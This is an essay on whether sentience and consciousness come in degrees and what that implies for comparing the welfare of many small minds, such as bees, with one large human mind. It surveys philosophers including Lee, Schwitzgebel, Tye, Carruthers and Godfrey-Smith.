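# Whether sentience comes in degrees, and what follows for creating many small minds or one large one

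## What it means for sentience to come in degrees

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Some philosophers hold that a creature either has this capacity or lacks it, while others hold that some creatures have more of it than others. A separate dispute is whether all sentient creatures feel equally strongly. Both disputes matter when comparing different kinds of minds. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, gives figures of 85 billion neurons for a human and 950,000 for a bee in an essay on brain size on his website, Reducing Suffering. The neurons in one human brain would therefore be enough for roughly 89,000 bee brains, which raises the question of whether the one large mind or the many small ones would hold more welfare.

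Counting neurons doesn't settle whether 89,000 bees have more welfare than one person. If bees feel nothing, they have no welfare. If each bee feels as strongly as a person, the bees together have 89,000 times the welfare of one person in a comparable state. If strength of feeling is proportional to the number of neurons, the bees together and the person have equal welfare. These answers differ partly because people disagree about minds, and partly because they use the same few words for different things.

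### Feeling, welfare and weight

*Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch 2022) distinguishes two common uses of "sentience". The broad use covers the capacity for any subjective experience, while the narrow use covers only the capacity for experiences with valence, meaning pleasantness or unpleasantness, such as pain, boredom, comfort and joy. We use the narrow sense here. Philosophers call the broad sense phenomenal consciousness. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it.

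A being could be conscious without being sentient if none of its experiences were pleasant or unpleasant. David DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, considers the possibility that insects are like this. David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, imagines "philosophical Vulcans", people who see, think and pursue goals such as advancing science but never feel pleasure or pain. He argues that killing one would be roughly as bad as killing an ordinary human. If he is right, a sum of pleasures and pains leaves out something that matters. The opening choice is about welfare, though, and most of the argument over large and small minds concerns how good or bad their experiences feel.

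A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel or fare at any one time. Ranges seem to differ even among people. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to physical pain and feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of good experiences. She appears to lack most of the lower half of the usual human range.

Moral weight is a different thing: how much a being's welfare counts in a sum, relative to a chosen standard, usually a human's. Nobody would infer from Cameron's unusual range that her happiness counts for less than other people's. The essay *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* draws much the same line for animals, between how good or bad an animal's life can be and how much the animal's welfare matters morally. (The essay measures the range over a life, where "welfare range"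 here refers to a moment.)

Two simple rules for assigning weight are the extremes of the debate. Size weighting gives a mind more weight the more neurons or complexity it has, while equality weighting gives every sentient mind the same weight. One formula covers both rules by giving a mind with *n* neurons a weight of *n*^α, where α is the size exponent. Every mind has a weight of 1 at α = 0, weight is proportional to neuron number at α = 1, and values between 0 and 1 give intermediate rules. Tomasik thinks that neither pure rule is quite right, but he remains undecided about how much size should matter.

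Finally, choosing between one mind and many requires a way to combine the welfare of different beings. On the total view, one population is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater. Someone who gives beings unequal weight multiplies each being's welfare by its weight before adding. The total view is contested, and someone who rejects it could agree with its supporters on every fact about bees and still deny that 89,000 small pleasures outweigh one large one.

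### Borderline cases and amounts

Whether a property can be indeterminate is easily confused with whether it is degreed. A property is indeterminate if there is no fact about whether some objects have it, and degreed if things can have it to a greater or lesser extent. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Andrew Lee (2023) distinguishes the two questions and gives examples showing that answering one does not settle the other.

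| | Comes in amounts | Does not come in amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Has borderline cases | warmth | being a tree |
| Has no borderline cases | mass | being a quark |

Mass comes in amounts, since a proton has more of it than an electron, but there is always a fact about whether a thing has any. There is also always a fact about whether something is a quark, one of the particles that make up protons, but no quark is more of a quark than another. Some woody plants fall between shrub and tree, and no measurement would settle which they are, because there is no hidden fact to find. Yet an oak is not more of a tree than a birch. When people do say that one plant is "more of a tree" than another, they usually mean that it is closer to the typical case. Warmth both comes in amounts and has borderline cases, since one bath can be warmer than another and there may be no fact about whether tepid bathwater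 is warm.

Lee made a similar point earlier in *Does sentience come in degrees?* (2020), a short commentary on a paper about invertebrate minds by Irina Mikhalevich and Russell Powell. They had asked whether sentience is "discrete" or spreads continuously through the animal world without a clear cut-off. Lee, who uses "sentience" for any experience at all, divides this into three questions: whether sentience is a matter of degree, whether the degrees, if there are any, form a continuum or a series of steps, and whether the concept is vague. He illustrates the steps with a dimmer switch that has ten settings. The light has ten levels of brightness and nothing in between, so its brightness comes in degrees that don't form a continuum. So a biologist who found sudden jumps in the evolution of experience would not have shown that experience lacks degrees. For vagueness, he compares "tall" with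 "scientist". Both words have unclear cases, but one person can be taller than another, while it makes little sense to say that one person is "more scientist" than another.

Philosophers disagree about where experience itself belongs in the table. Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that there are cases in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is something it is like to be a given entity. Jonathan Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, argues that there can be no such cases. They disagree only about borderline cases, so one could agree with either of them and still hold that experience comes in amounts, or that it doesn't.

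### Presence, amount and equality

Discussions of small minds often run together three claims that need separate defences:

- Presence: at any given moment a being either feels something or feels nothing, and there are no borderline cases.
- No amounts: among beings that feel, none is more sentient than any other.
- Equal strength: all beings that feel at all can feel equally strongly, so that a bee's worst pain is as bad as a person's.

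It is tempting to treat the claims about amounts and strength as consequences of the claim about presence. They aren't.

*The Negative Semantic Argument* (The Brains Blog, 2020) says in one passage that any mental state either is phenomenally conscious or isn't, and almost immediately adds that talk of degrees makes no sense. The passage allows that people can be more or less awake, and gives the example of a patient on a hospital trolley who is barely conscious as the anaesthetic takes effect. It argues that being only partly awake is still definitely like something. If so, the patient is having some experience, but the example gives no reason to deny that there might be less of it than an hour before. The argument needs a further premise about what an amount of experience would have to be.

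Simon's position shows that the combination is coherent, because he holds half of what the blog post rejects. He compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it shines at all. He is prepared to allow that consciousness comes in degrees of intensity, but he denies that statements about who is conscious come in degrees of truth. "The patient is conscious" would be either completely true or completely false, however faint the experience.

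Many ordinary words work this way. A rod with any bend in it is bent, and one bent rod can be more bent than another. Linguists say such adjectives have a minimum standard, meaning that any amount above zero is enough for the word to apply. "Tall" works differently, since everyone has some height and the word applies only above a threshold that shifts with context. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that "conscious" sometimes works like "bent", so it makes sense to ask whether one creature is more conscious than another. A fact about how a word works doesn't establish that creatures differ in how conscious they are, but it removes one reason for thinking that they couldn't.

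Let *s* be a being's amount of sentience, with *s* = 0 for a rock and *s* > 0 for anything that feels. The boundary at zero is sharp even if *s* can take many values above it. If a human has *s* = 10 and a bee has *s* = 1, presence holds but the claim that there are no amounts fails. Now suppose *s* can only be 0 or 1, and the human and the bee both have *s* = 1. Beings that feel then don't differ in their amount of sentience. But the human's worst pain might still have a value of −100 and the bee's a value of −2, so presence holds and equal strength fails. The numbers are invented and show only that each combination is possible without contradiction.

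Somebody could object that the strength of a being's feelings is its amount of sentience. In that case the second scenario is impossible, because the difference in pain would already be a difference in *s*. But the first scenario would still be possible, so the objection doesn't show that either amount or strength can be derived from presence. There is also reason to resist the objection, because intensity is only one of several aspects of experience that Lee, in his commentary, listed as coming in degrees. Others include duration, complexity, precision and the number of distinct experiences an organism can have. A person might have a far more complex and precise experience than a bee, and so count as more conscious by those measures, while the bee's pain was just as intense. Lee advised discussing such aspects directly and avoiding the phrase "degree of sentience" until its meaning was clearer.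 He is more confident in his 2023 article, where he argues that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees.

Tomasik thinks dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above the physical brain, explains a common bias towards treating all conscious minds as equal. If consciousness is an invisible property that a brain either has or lacks, it is natural to assume that every brain that has it has it equally. This seems to explain why people infer equal strength from mere presence. But he also says that once people think of consciousness as a collection of computations, treating all conscious minds as equal becomes "almost obviously untenable", because the minds differ so much in construction and complexity. Those differences don't by themselves imply that some minds feel more strongly than others. Two thermometers can differ in almost every detail of their construction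 and still have the same maximum reading. A physicalist needs an argument to claim either that bees and humans feel equally strongly or that they don't.

### Two ways to count for less

Suppose a raccoon's pain counts for less than a person's in some decision. That could be because the raccoon feels less pain, or because the same pain matters less when a raccoon has it. DeGrazia gave these two possibilities their standard names in *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008). Setting aside indirect effects, Tomasik illustrates them with a case in which somebody hits a human and a raccoon.

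In the Unequal Interests Model, the blow causes the human 10 units of suffering and the raccoon 5. A unit of suffering counts the same whoever has it, and hitting the human is worse because it causes more suffering. In the Unequal Consideration Model, the blow causes each of them 5 units, but hitting the human is still worse because the human's suffering receives more weight. Only the second model departs from the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration.

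The same ambiguity affects the bees. Two people might agree that a bee's pain should count a thousandth as much as a human's, but for different reasons. One might think that bees feel a thousandth as much, in which case evidence about their nervous systems and behaviour could change her mind. The other might think that bees may well feel as much as people do but that their feelings matter less morally. He needs a moral argument for that discount, because experiments on bees can't show whether their feelings matter less. Claims about degrees of sentience are relevant mainly to the first view.

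Tomasik doubts that DeGrazia's models can always be clearly distinguished. He grants that the distinction would be real if suffering could be measured plainly, for example by identifying a definite group of "pain neurons" in both species and counting how often they fired. Raccoons would presumably have fewer of these neurons, which would be a case of unequal interests, and any bonus for humans on top of the count would be unequal consideration. But he thinks suffering is a looser concept than this, and that saying a human suffers more partly means that we care more about the human. The numbers −10 and −5 would then already contain a moral judgment. The strength of this objection depends on his view that there is no objective amount of suffering to discover. Someone who believes that pains have real strengths, however hard they are to measure, can still distinguish the models in principle.

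In practice, people risk counting the same difference twice. Tomasik notes that DeGrazia himself seems to treat differences in sentience as a matter of unequal consideration. He suggests that this might make sense if people first put every creature's welfare on the same scale, say from 0 to 1, and only then applied a weight for sentience. This procedure is consistent, because the common scale removes any difference in strength and the weight restores it. It counts the difference twice if the welfare figures still contain it. The raccoon's −5 is already half the human's −10 because the raccoon feels less. Multiplying it by a further weight of one half for the same reason gives −2.5, which makes hitting the human look four times as bad as hitting the raccoon, when the difference in feeling makes it only twice as bad.

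## The case that a being either feels or does not

Few state this view more strongly than Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who edits the journal *Animal Sentience*. In a short post, *Feeling vs. Moving*, he says that an organism either has the capacity to feel, even if its feelings are weak and fleeting, or lacks it completely. He accepts that feelings themselves differ in quality, intensity and duration. A hard kick feels worse than a light tap, and sedatives can dim feelings that a general anaesthetic would switch off. In his view, mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and probably most or all invertebrates can feel, while rhododendrons, bacteria, fungi and existing robots can't.

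Harnad includes neutral feelings, and the other philosophers in this dispute are also arguing about experience in general. Their arguments still bear on sentience, because a being with no experiences can't have good or bad ones. A sharp boundary between having experiences and having none would therefore limit which beings could be sentient, even if the line between neutral and unpleasant experiences were blurred.

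Harnad asserts the boundary without arguing for it. He seems to have in mind that even the faintest feeling is already a feeling. That is true, but it doesn't rule out borderline cases. Even the lightest rain is rain, yet there may be no fact about whether a thick mist counts as rain. To show that the boundary is sharp, Harnad would need a reason to think that feeling has no such borderline cases.

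### Why a half-felt state seems inconceivable

The philosophers Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have both tried to supply that reason. Their arguments differ in detail but roughly fit this outline:

1. If a concept has borderline cases, someone who fully understands it can conceive of such a case and see why it is borderline.
2. We fully understand the concept of a conscious state, yet we can't conceive of a state that is neither definitely felt nor definitely unfelt.
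3. So our concept of a conscious state has no borderline cases.
4. That concept is correct about the states it describes.
5. So every state is either definitely conscious or definitely not.

Baldness illustrates the first premise. Anyone who knows the word can picture a row of men, each with one hair fewer than the last, with doubtful cases somewhere in the middle. In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague* (2008), Antony gives four conditions for conceiving borderline cases and argues that "conscious state" fails some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, consciousness has nothing that corresponds to the hairs. Having a point of view already implies being conscious, so it can't build up before consciousness begins. Brain structure can build up gradually, but our concept of consciousness is neutral between materialism and dualism, and understanding it doesn't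 tell us which stage of the buildup would be the doubtful case.

Simon starts from the principle that every borderline case has a positive description that would show a competent speaker what makes it borderline. He argues that no physical description could do this for experience if zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to people but without experience, are conceivable. In that case, even a complete physical description of a creature leaves open whether it has any experience, so it could not show that the creature is a borderline case. Descriptions of experience could not show this either. Drifting off to sleep or straining to hear a fading sound might seem to involve a halfway state, but both are also consistent with an exact moment at which the experience stops. The argument requires only that zombies be conceivable, which many materialists accept while denying that zombies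 could exist.

In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Michael Tye claims that nobody can conceive of a borderline case of consciousness and that the best explanation is that there are none. This argument is more modest than Simon's, since a better explanation of why we can't conceive of one would defeat it. Tye had previously defended the opposite view, that borderline cases exist, as Schwitzgebel noted in a blog post, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021).

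### Brains that change by small steps

The main argument against this view comes from biology. In the line of ancestors from a single-celled organism to a living person, each generation differed only slightly from the one before. If experience has a sharp boundary, some creature in that line felt something although its parents never did. A foetus would likewise have a first moment of experience, even though its brain was almost identical a second earlier. We know of nothing in evolution or foetal development that makes one step special.

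Schwitzgebel sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line divides the conscious from the rest, or some cases are indeterminate. He argues that the first two don't avoid the choice between a sharp line and indeterminacy. Most people who believe that every electron is conscious will still deny that every scattered collection of electrons is a further conscious being, so they need a boundary between the collections that are and those that aren't. The leading scientific theories favour indeterminacy. Global workspace theory, for instance, ties consciousness to information being widely available across the brain, and other theories tie it to flexible learning. Availability and flexibility both come in degrees, and these theories give no reason to expect experience to begin at a precise amount of either.

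The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) that if materialism is true, experience must have arisen gradually, like the nervous systems and behaviour that underlie it. All known cells sense conditions and respond to them. The small polyp *Hydra* has four separate nerve nets with specialised roles. The worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, uses some of its circuitry to account for how its own movements affect its senses, a rudimentary way of tracking self and other. On his account, experience took shape as animals began to combine such abilities, especially once predators and better eyes made sensing and moving more demanding.

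Godfrey-Smith thinks it looks like dualism to say that the biology changed smoothly but experience began suddenly, although he accepts that an abrupt change in the biology would avoid the charge. He also denies that gradualism implies that feeling is everywhere. Saying that experience arose gradually doesn't mean that bacteria or plants feel, just as saying that height comes in degrees doesn't make more people tall. The gradual change might even have been recent, if experience depends on sophisticated abilities that few animals have.

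Defenders of a sharp boundary can reply that gradual causes sometimes have sudden effects. Water cools steadily and then freezes, and a beam bends a little more with each kilogram until it snaps. Schwitzgebel raises two difficulties. First, freezing and snapping take time, so they have intermediate stages, and someone who rules out borderline cases in principle can't allow even a millisecond of them. Second, many of water's properties change together when it freezes. We don't always find a comparable change when people fall asleep, go under an anaesthetic or develop before birth, and abilities across the animal kingdom form something close to a continuum. The defender could say that experience begins abruptly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly change, but then experience would seem to make almost no difference to what a creature does.

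Perhaps experience begins abruptly, but in a tiny amount. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because having one penny is definitely different from having no money, although it buys next to nothing. He objects that it's hard to find an animal with so little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it has visual experience at all, it presumably experiences more than a single grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails, and the search for something simple enough soon leads towards thermostats. But this objection assumes that an animal's experience is about as rich as its senses. Godfrey-Smith reports that, according to many recent theories, people process a great deal of what they see without experiencing it. A defender of the Luminous Penny View could say that a lizard also sees a lot but experiences very little of it. Schwitzgebel finds such views odd, but that isn't a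 strong reason to rule them out.

A materialist could also accept an exact cut-off in the brain. In a review titled *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget take the old hypothesis that consciousness consists in neural oscillations of roughly 40 hertz and sharpen it to a range from 39.12409825 to 40.185282624 hertz. Given an equally exact definition of "neural", every brain state would fall either inside the range or outside it. A minute physical difference at the edge of the range would then make the difference between feeling and not feeling, and nobody could say why the edge was there. Mendelovici and Bourget consider this a serious drawback, but point out that a materialist could still hold the position. Gradual evolution therefore makes any particular boundary look arbitrary, which counts against a sharp boundary without ruling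 it out.

Tye proposes a more drastic solution. He accepts that the relevant brain processes come in degrees, so he assigns the all-or-nothing property to the particles that make up the brain. He proposes that every fundamental particle has consciousness*, a bare form of experience with no particular character. When particles form brain states that are ready to guide action and deliberation, those states inherit consciousness*, and what they represent gives the experience its character. A rock has no such states, so the rock as a whole has no experience.

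This doesn't give Tye a sharp line between animals. It can be vague whether a nervous system has states of the right kind, so Schwitzgebel, like Mendelovici and Bourget, reads him as allowing that it can be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious. His critics also doubt that even consciousness* stays sharp in whole animals, because its transfer depends on the same vague arrangement of parts. Tye answers that a sharp property can play a vague role. That may be so, but it doesn't explain what determines whether a half-suitable arrangement receives the property, so his theory doesn't tell us whether earthworms are definitely conscious or definitely not.

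### Whether imagination is a fair test

Schwitzgebel replies to the inconceivability argument that people who try to imagine a borderline state are attempting something incoherent. They try to imagine what it would be like to be in one, but a borderline state isn't determinately like anything, so whatever they imagine will be something else. He compares this to searching for borderline-bald men through a filter that shows only the definitely bald. A review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* offers a related explanation, based on Thomas Nagel's idea that we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a state resembling it. If that is right, an attempt to imagine a borderline experience would be at best a borderline success.

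Antony anticipated an objection of this kind and replied that the limits of introspection don't show that the boundary is vague. Schwitzgebel agrees. He uses those limits only to explain why we can't picture borderline cases. His reason for believing in such cases is that brains vary by small steps.

He also doubts that we fully understand the concept of consciousness, as the second premise requires. People in 1500 might have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold and that there was a sharp line between living and nonliving things, when the truth is closer to the reverse. They could still use the words "gold" and "life" to talk about real things. Antony himself allows that our concept of consciousness might change from sharp to graded as we learn more.

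Tye rejects the comparison with life. People once thought that living things contained a vital force, and when biologists gave up that idea, they could accept viruses as borderline cases. Tye argues that a similar change in our concept of consciousness would mean that experience had never existed, which seems absurd in a way that the absence of a vital force does not. The *Notre Dame* reviewer answers that we could stop thinking of experience as involving something non-physical without denying that experience exists, and that this idea may be what makes experience seem to have a sharp boundary.

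The reviewer's answer is good, but its comparison with life has a weakness. Once we know everything a virus can do, it hardly seems worth asking whether it is really alive. But many people think we could know everything about a snail's nervous system and still not know whether it feels. Whether they are right depends on whether materialism is true, so the analogy is unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubts materialism.

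In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argued that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of several theories are false. These include the theory that experiences are brain states, the theory that they are whatever plays certain functional roles, and forms of dualism that link experience to complex physical properties. Schwitzgebel sees a similar conflict but rejects the sharp edge, because he is more confident that experience has a broadly natural basis. He recognises that philosophers such as Simon may reason in the opposite direction. The fourth premise, that our concept is correct, is hard for a materialist to defend without an exact cut-off of the kind Mendelovici and Bourget describe. Someone who thinks experience is a basic feature of the world has much less reason to give up that premise.

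### Carruthers on other animals

In his post on The Brains Blog, Peter Carruthers rejected all talk of degrees of phenomenal consciousness. His view of other animals is very different from Harnad's. He thinks that a given mental state of an adult human is either phenomenally conscious or not, but he doesn't think the same is true of a monkey's or a honeybee's states.

He reaches this view through global workspace theory. In humans, he says, neural activity either crosses a threshold and spreads widely through the brain or it doesn't, so there is a clear difference between conscious and unconscious states. Other animals have systems that resemble the human one in some respects and differ in others. The theory therefore applies to them only to some degree, which can't settle whether they are conscious if consciousness has no degrees. We learn what "conscious" means, in this sense, from our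 own states, and that meaning doesn't determine how close the resemblance must be for the word to apply to another species. He concludes that there is no fact of the matter, so any boundary we drew would be chosen rather than discovered. In a comment under the post, he extends the conclusion to human infants, young children and some adults with brain damage.

This indeterminacy is broader than Schwitzgebel's. Schwitzgebel takes dogs to be definitely conscious and sea sponges to be definitely not, with the unclear cases between them, while Carruthers thinks there is no fact about whether any nonhuman animal is conscious. Part of the difference is that the problem, as Carruthers sees it, is closer to an example of David Papineau's that Schwitzgebel discusses than to finding the edge of a known property such as baldness. In Papineau's example, people have a word for whale oil, and then a petroleum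 product arrives that looks and works just like it. There may be no fact about whether the word covers the new product, because nobody ever settled whether the word named a particular substance or anything that did the same job.

Carruthers adds that none of this matters "in the slightest". He argues that if we knew everything about how a bee's mind works, there would be no further fact about an inner light left to learn. Eric Thomson, commenting on the post, objected that a theory is incomplete if we can't use it to tell which creatures have experience. Carruthers replied that Thomson was assuming experience is something over and above the processes the theory describes, which Carruthers denies.

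Carruthers's claim about humans also depends on the threshold being sharp. Schwitzgebel cites studies that found brain activity partway between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he suggests that information might also become available to only some parts of a system, which would allow a state to cross the threshold partway. If adult humans have such states, Carruthers's reasoning seems to imply that there is no fact about whether those are conscious either.

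### Can moral status rest on a blurred property?

Indeterminacy makes welfare hard to add up. Suppose there is no fact about whether bees feel, but a bee that did feel would contribute *w* units of welfare. The contribution of 89,000 bees is then indeterminate between zero and 89,000*w*, and further research on bees wouldn't narrow the range.

The philosopher François Kammerer concluded in 2022 that sentience, by which he means any experience, is a poor basis for moral status. He assumes that materialism is true and that introspection partly misleads us about what experience is. On these assumptions, the word "conscious" must refer to whichever physical process best matches our introspective judgments. Other species have processes that resemble it more or less closely, so in some cases only an arbitrary decision about the word could settle whether they are conscious. Kammerer holds that moral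 status can't depend on such a decision, and he would rather base it on what creatures want. On this approach, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop.

The claim that moral status must be determinate is the weakest part of this argument. We already base serious moral decisions on vague properties, such as whether a teenager is mature enough to refuse treatment. Wanting has unclear cases too. Kammerer accepts that it comes in degrees, perhaps starting with the simplest responses of bacteria, and lets its moral importance vary with the degree. Someone who thinks sentience comes in amounts could do the same. If feelings near the boundary were very slight, *w* would be small, and much less would depend on whether a creature was definitely sentient. If even the least sentient creatures feel strongly, this reply doesn't work, and Kammerer's worry has more force.

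### Above the boundary

In *Affective sentience and moral protection* (2020), Powell and Mikhalevich suggest that sentience, like pregnancy, may be all-or-nothing, while its content varies in kind and degree. They also point out that it's easier to meet the needs of an organism that cares about one or two things than those of one that cares about many. In a lecture, *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023), Godfrey-Smith uses the term "partial gradualism" for the idea that experience begins at a definite point and then varies by degrees. He compares it to hopping onto an escalator.

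How much small minds matter depends greatly on how strong feeling is when it starts. If it starts abruptly at considerable strength, even the simplest creature that feels might suffer badly. If it starts very faint, each of the simplest creatures might add almost nothing to the total, and it could take an enormous number of them to outweigh one person.

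## The case that some beings are more conscious than others

Godfrey-Smith's escalator requires that one conscious creature can be more conscious than another. Several philosophers think this idea is confused. Some say that a creature is either conscious or not, so there are no degrees. Others say that conscious creatures differ in too many ways to be ranked. Andrew Lee has answered both objections, and anyone who claims that a person is more conscious than a bee needs his answers or similar ones. Most of this argument is again about experience of any kind, including neutral experience.

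### Having some and having more

In his post on The Brains Blog, Carruthers infers directly from the claim that a mental state is either conscious or not that consciousness doesn't come in degrees. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), Lee answers arguments of this form with a parallel argument that, because everything either has a size or doesn't, nothing is larger than anything else. The premise is true, since a brick has a size and the number seven doesn't, but the conclusion is absurd.

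An argument on the other side, that consciousness itself comes in degrees because experiences can be more or less intense, vivid and complex, is equally bad. Lee points out in *The Light & the Room* that trees vary in height, age and number of leaves, although no tree is more of a tree than another. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen raised a similar difficulty in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). One person can be conscious of more things than another, but, in a line that Powell and Mikhalevich quote with approval, "to be conscious of more is not to be more conscious". Somebody in a crowded market takes in more than somebody lying in a dark bedroom, but both are having experiences, and it isn't obvious that the first is more conscious.

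Lee uses the common metaphor of the lights being on inside to distinguish two senses of "consciousness". It can mean the light, which he calls subjectivity, or whatever makes a creature feel some way at all. It can also mean the illuminated room, which he calls phenomenal character, or the particular way it feels to be that creature. Two creatures could have the same light but very different rooms. The question about degrees makes most sense when it concerns the light, because we can ask whether it shines more brightly in some creatures than in others, but it is hard to say what it would mean for one way of feeling to be greater than another.

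Lee rejects the size of the room as a measure of consciousness. An unlit room still has a size, so by that measure a creature with no experience would have some consciousness. The same reasoning counts against treating the number of neurons as the amount of consciousness, since someone under a deep general anaesthetic has as many neurons as before. The number of neurons might still limit how much consciousness a normally working brain can have, but that claim needs separate evidence.

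Defenders of degrees can also appeal to the way people talk, as when relatives say that a patient is more conscious than she was yesterday. Carruthers can explain such remarks as being about something that uncontroversially comes in degrees, such as wakefulness or perceptual awareness, which is slight when somebody barely makes out a shape in the mist. Lee and Mankowitz think that this isn't the whole explanation, and that "conscious" is sometimes gradable even when it means having experience. They accept that on either view some competent speakers seem to be confused about what the word means, which both sides need to explain.

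Philosophers define experience with the phrase "something it is like", which is awkward to use in comparisons, but this is weak evidence against degrees of consciousness. "There is more something it is like to be a dog than a bee" is barely English, but so is "The brick more has a size than the pebble", and the brick is still larger. The awkward grammar therefore doesn't make "Are people more conscious than bees?" a meaningless question.

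### Too many ways to differ

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) say in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* that it "barely makes sense" to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. Their worry began in medicine, where doctors have long placed patients on a scale from coma to full wakefulness. Bayne and other critics objected that such a scale leaves out important differences between patients. Birch and colleagues expect the differences between species to be even greater, so they propose describing each species by a profile with five dimensions.

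| Dimension | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail an animal consciously perceives with a given sense | Elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than people and less detailed visual ones |
| Evaluative richness | How many good and bad things an animal weighs at once, and how finely | Rats put up with a colder chamber to reach a sweeter drink |
| Unity | How far experience at one moment forms a single point of view | In nearly all pigeons, learning doesn't transfer between the eyes for the upper and side parts of the view |
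| Temporality | How far experience forms a continuous stream, with recall and planning | California scrub-jays plan where to store food |
| Selfhood | How far an animal is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Cleaner wrasse, a kind of fish, reportedly scrape at a mark they have seen in a mirror, though the result is disputed |

Lee argues that a property can have many dimensions and still come in degrees, as health and athleticism do. He is answering the objection that an elephant and a person seem to have no overall ranking, because the elephant has the better sense of smell and the person has better vision. In his 2023 article, he notes that a watermelon is bigger than an apple or a banana, even if there is no good answer to whether the apple or the banana is bigger. This is a partial ordering, in which some pairs have a definite order and others don't. If consciousness works like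 this, a human could be more conscious than a bee even if humans and octopuses can't be ranked.

Birch and colleagues already compare species within single senses. They say that the richness of vision depends on how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it can notice and how well it sorts what it sees into categories, so a species that does better on all three has richer visual experience overall. The same rule could extend to whole profiles, making one species more conscious than another if it leads on every dimension. Their framework therefore leaves room for meaningful comparisons between species, though few of them may have answers. Even a person might not lead a bee on every dimension, since bees can see ultraviolet light. Each added dimension makes a lead on all of them less likely, and Dung and Newen have extended the list to ten, according to *All animals are conscious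 in their own way*.

A partial ordering is also not enough for adding up welfare. Knowing that a watermelon is bigger than a banana doesn't tell us how many bananas equal one watermelon, and the answer would be very different if we measured length rather than volume. Comparing 89,000 bees with one person likewise requires a ratio. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't yet put numbers on all five dimensions, and even if they could, someone would still have to decide how to weigh planning against smell.

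Lee also replies that these dimensions mostly describe the ways experiences can feel, rather than subjectivity itself. Nobody doubts that experiences differ in countless respects. Subjectivity might vary in far fewer, perhaps only one, or it might not vary at all. A single scale of subjectivity therefore remains possible, but if Lee is right, tests of memory, planning and self-recognition may provide no evidence of where a being falls on it.

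Veit (2022), in *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, thinks that sentience has many dimensions and comes in degrees. He was commenting on a review by Crump and colleagues, who used a list of criteria to judge whether crabs, shrimps and their relatives can feel pain. The evidence was stronger for some groups than for others. Veit suggests calling penaeid shrimps "quasi-sentient" instead of reporting medium confidence that they are sentient. Veit and Huebner (2020), in *Drawing the boundaries of animal sentience*, had already questioned the assumption of a clear line between sentient and nonsentient animals.

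Confidence and degree have different implications for welfare. Suppose that a fully sentient shrimp in pain has −1 unit of welfare. If there is a 50 per cent chance that shrimps are fully sentient and a 50 per cent chance that they feel nothing, a thousand shrimps in pain have either −1,000 units between them or none. If they are certainly half-sentient, and half-sentience halves the pain, they have −500. The expected total is the same, but in the second case we know that something bad is happening. (Veit's "quasi-sentience" might instead mean that there is no fact about whether shrimps feel, in which case neither calculation applies.)

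Veit's argument for preferring degrees is weak as it stands. A long and varied list of criteria doesn't show that the thing it detects is varied or gradual. Doctors can detect a pregnancy with a urine test, a blood test or a scan, but pregnancy doesn't come in degrees. Confidence that shrimps are sentient may also be low only because few people have studied them, and a new experiment could raise it without making them feel any more. Veit's stronger argument is that if sentience turns out to be a bundle of functional capacities, then an animal can have more or fewer of them, and have each to a greater or lesser extent. This argument and Lee's both depend on what sentience is.

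### More of whatever consciousness is

According to Lee, being more conscious than another creature means having more of whatever consciousness is. To work out what a theory of consciousness implies about degrees, we can identify the property that, according to the theory, makes a creature feel some way at all, and ask whether a creature can have more or less of it. Lee thinks that many theories, perhaps most, imply that consciousness comes in degrees. But because we don't yet know what consciousness is, we can't use this analysis alone to determine whether any creature is more conscious than another.

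Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is the clearest example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information, which its proponents measure with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is the information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately.

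Φ is meant to measure the information a system carries about its own future beyond what its parts carry separately, although the actual definitions are more complicated. In a simple example, two switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and at every tick of a clock each takes the position the other had a moment before. The positions of both switches together predict both next positions, which amounts to two bits of information. But each switch's position gives no information about its own next position, so all of the information belongs to the pair. If the switches are rewired so that each keeps its own position, the pair still carries two bits about its future, but each switch carries one of those bits by itself, so the pair adds nothing beyond its parts.

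According to integrated information theory, any system with Φ above zero is conscious, and its Φ is the amount of consciousness it has. The theory notoriously implies that a very simple two-dimensional grid with ten times the Φ of your brain would have ten times your amount of consciousness, as Adam Pautz describes in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2015). Pautz agrees that this is weird, but his more basic complaint, developed in *What Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?* (2019), is that it isn't clear what scientists and philosophers mean by an amount of consciousness. The grid presumably doesn't see ten times as many colours as you do, and nobody has said what else it would have ten times as much of.

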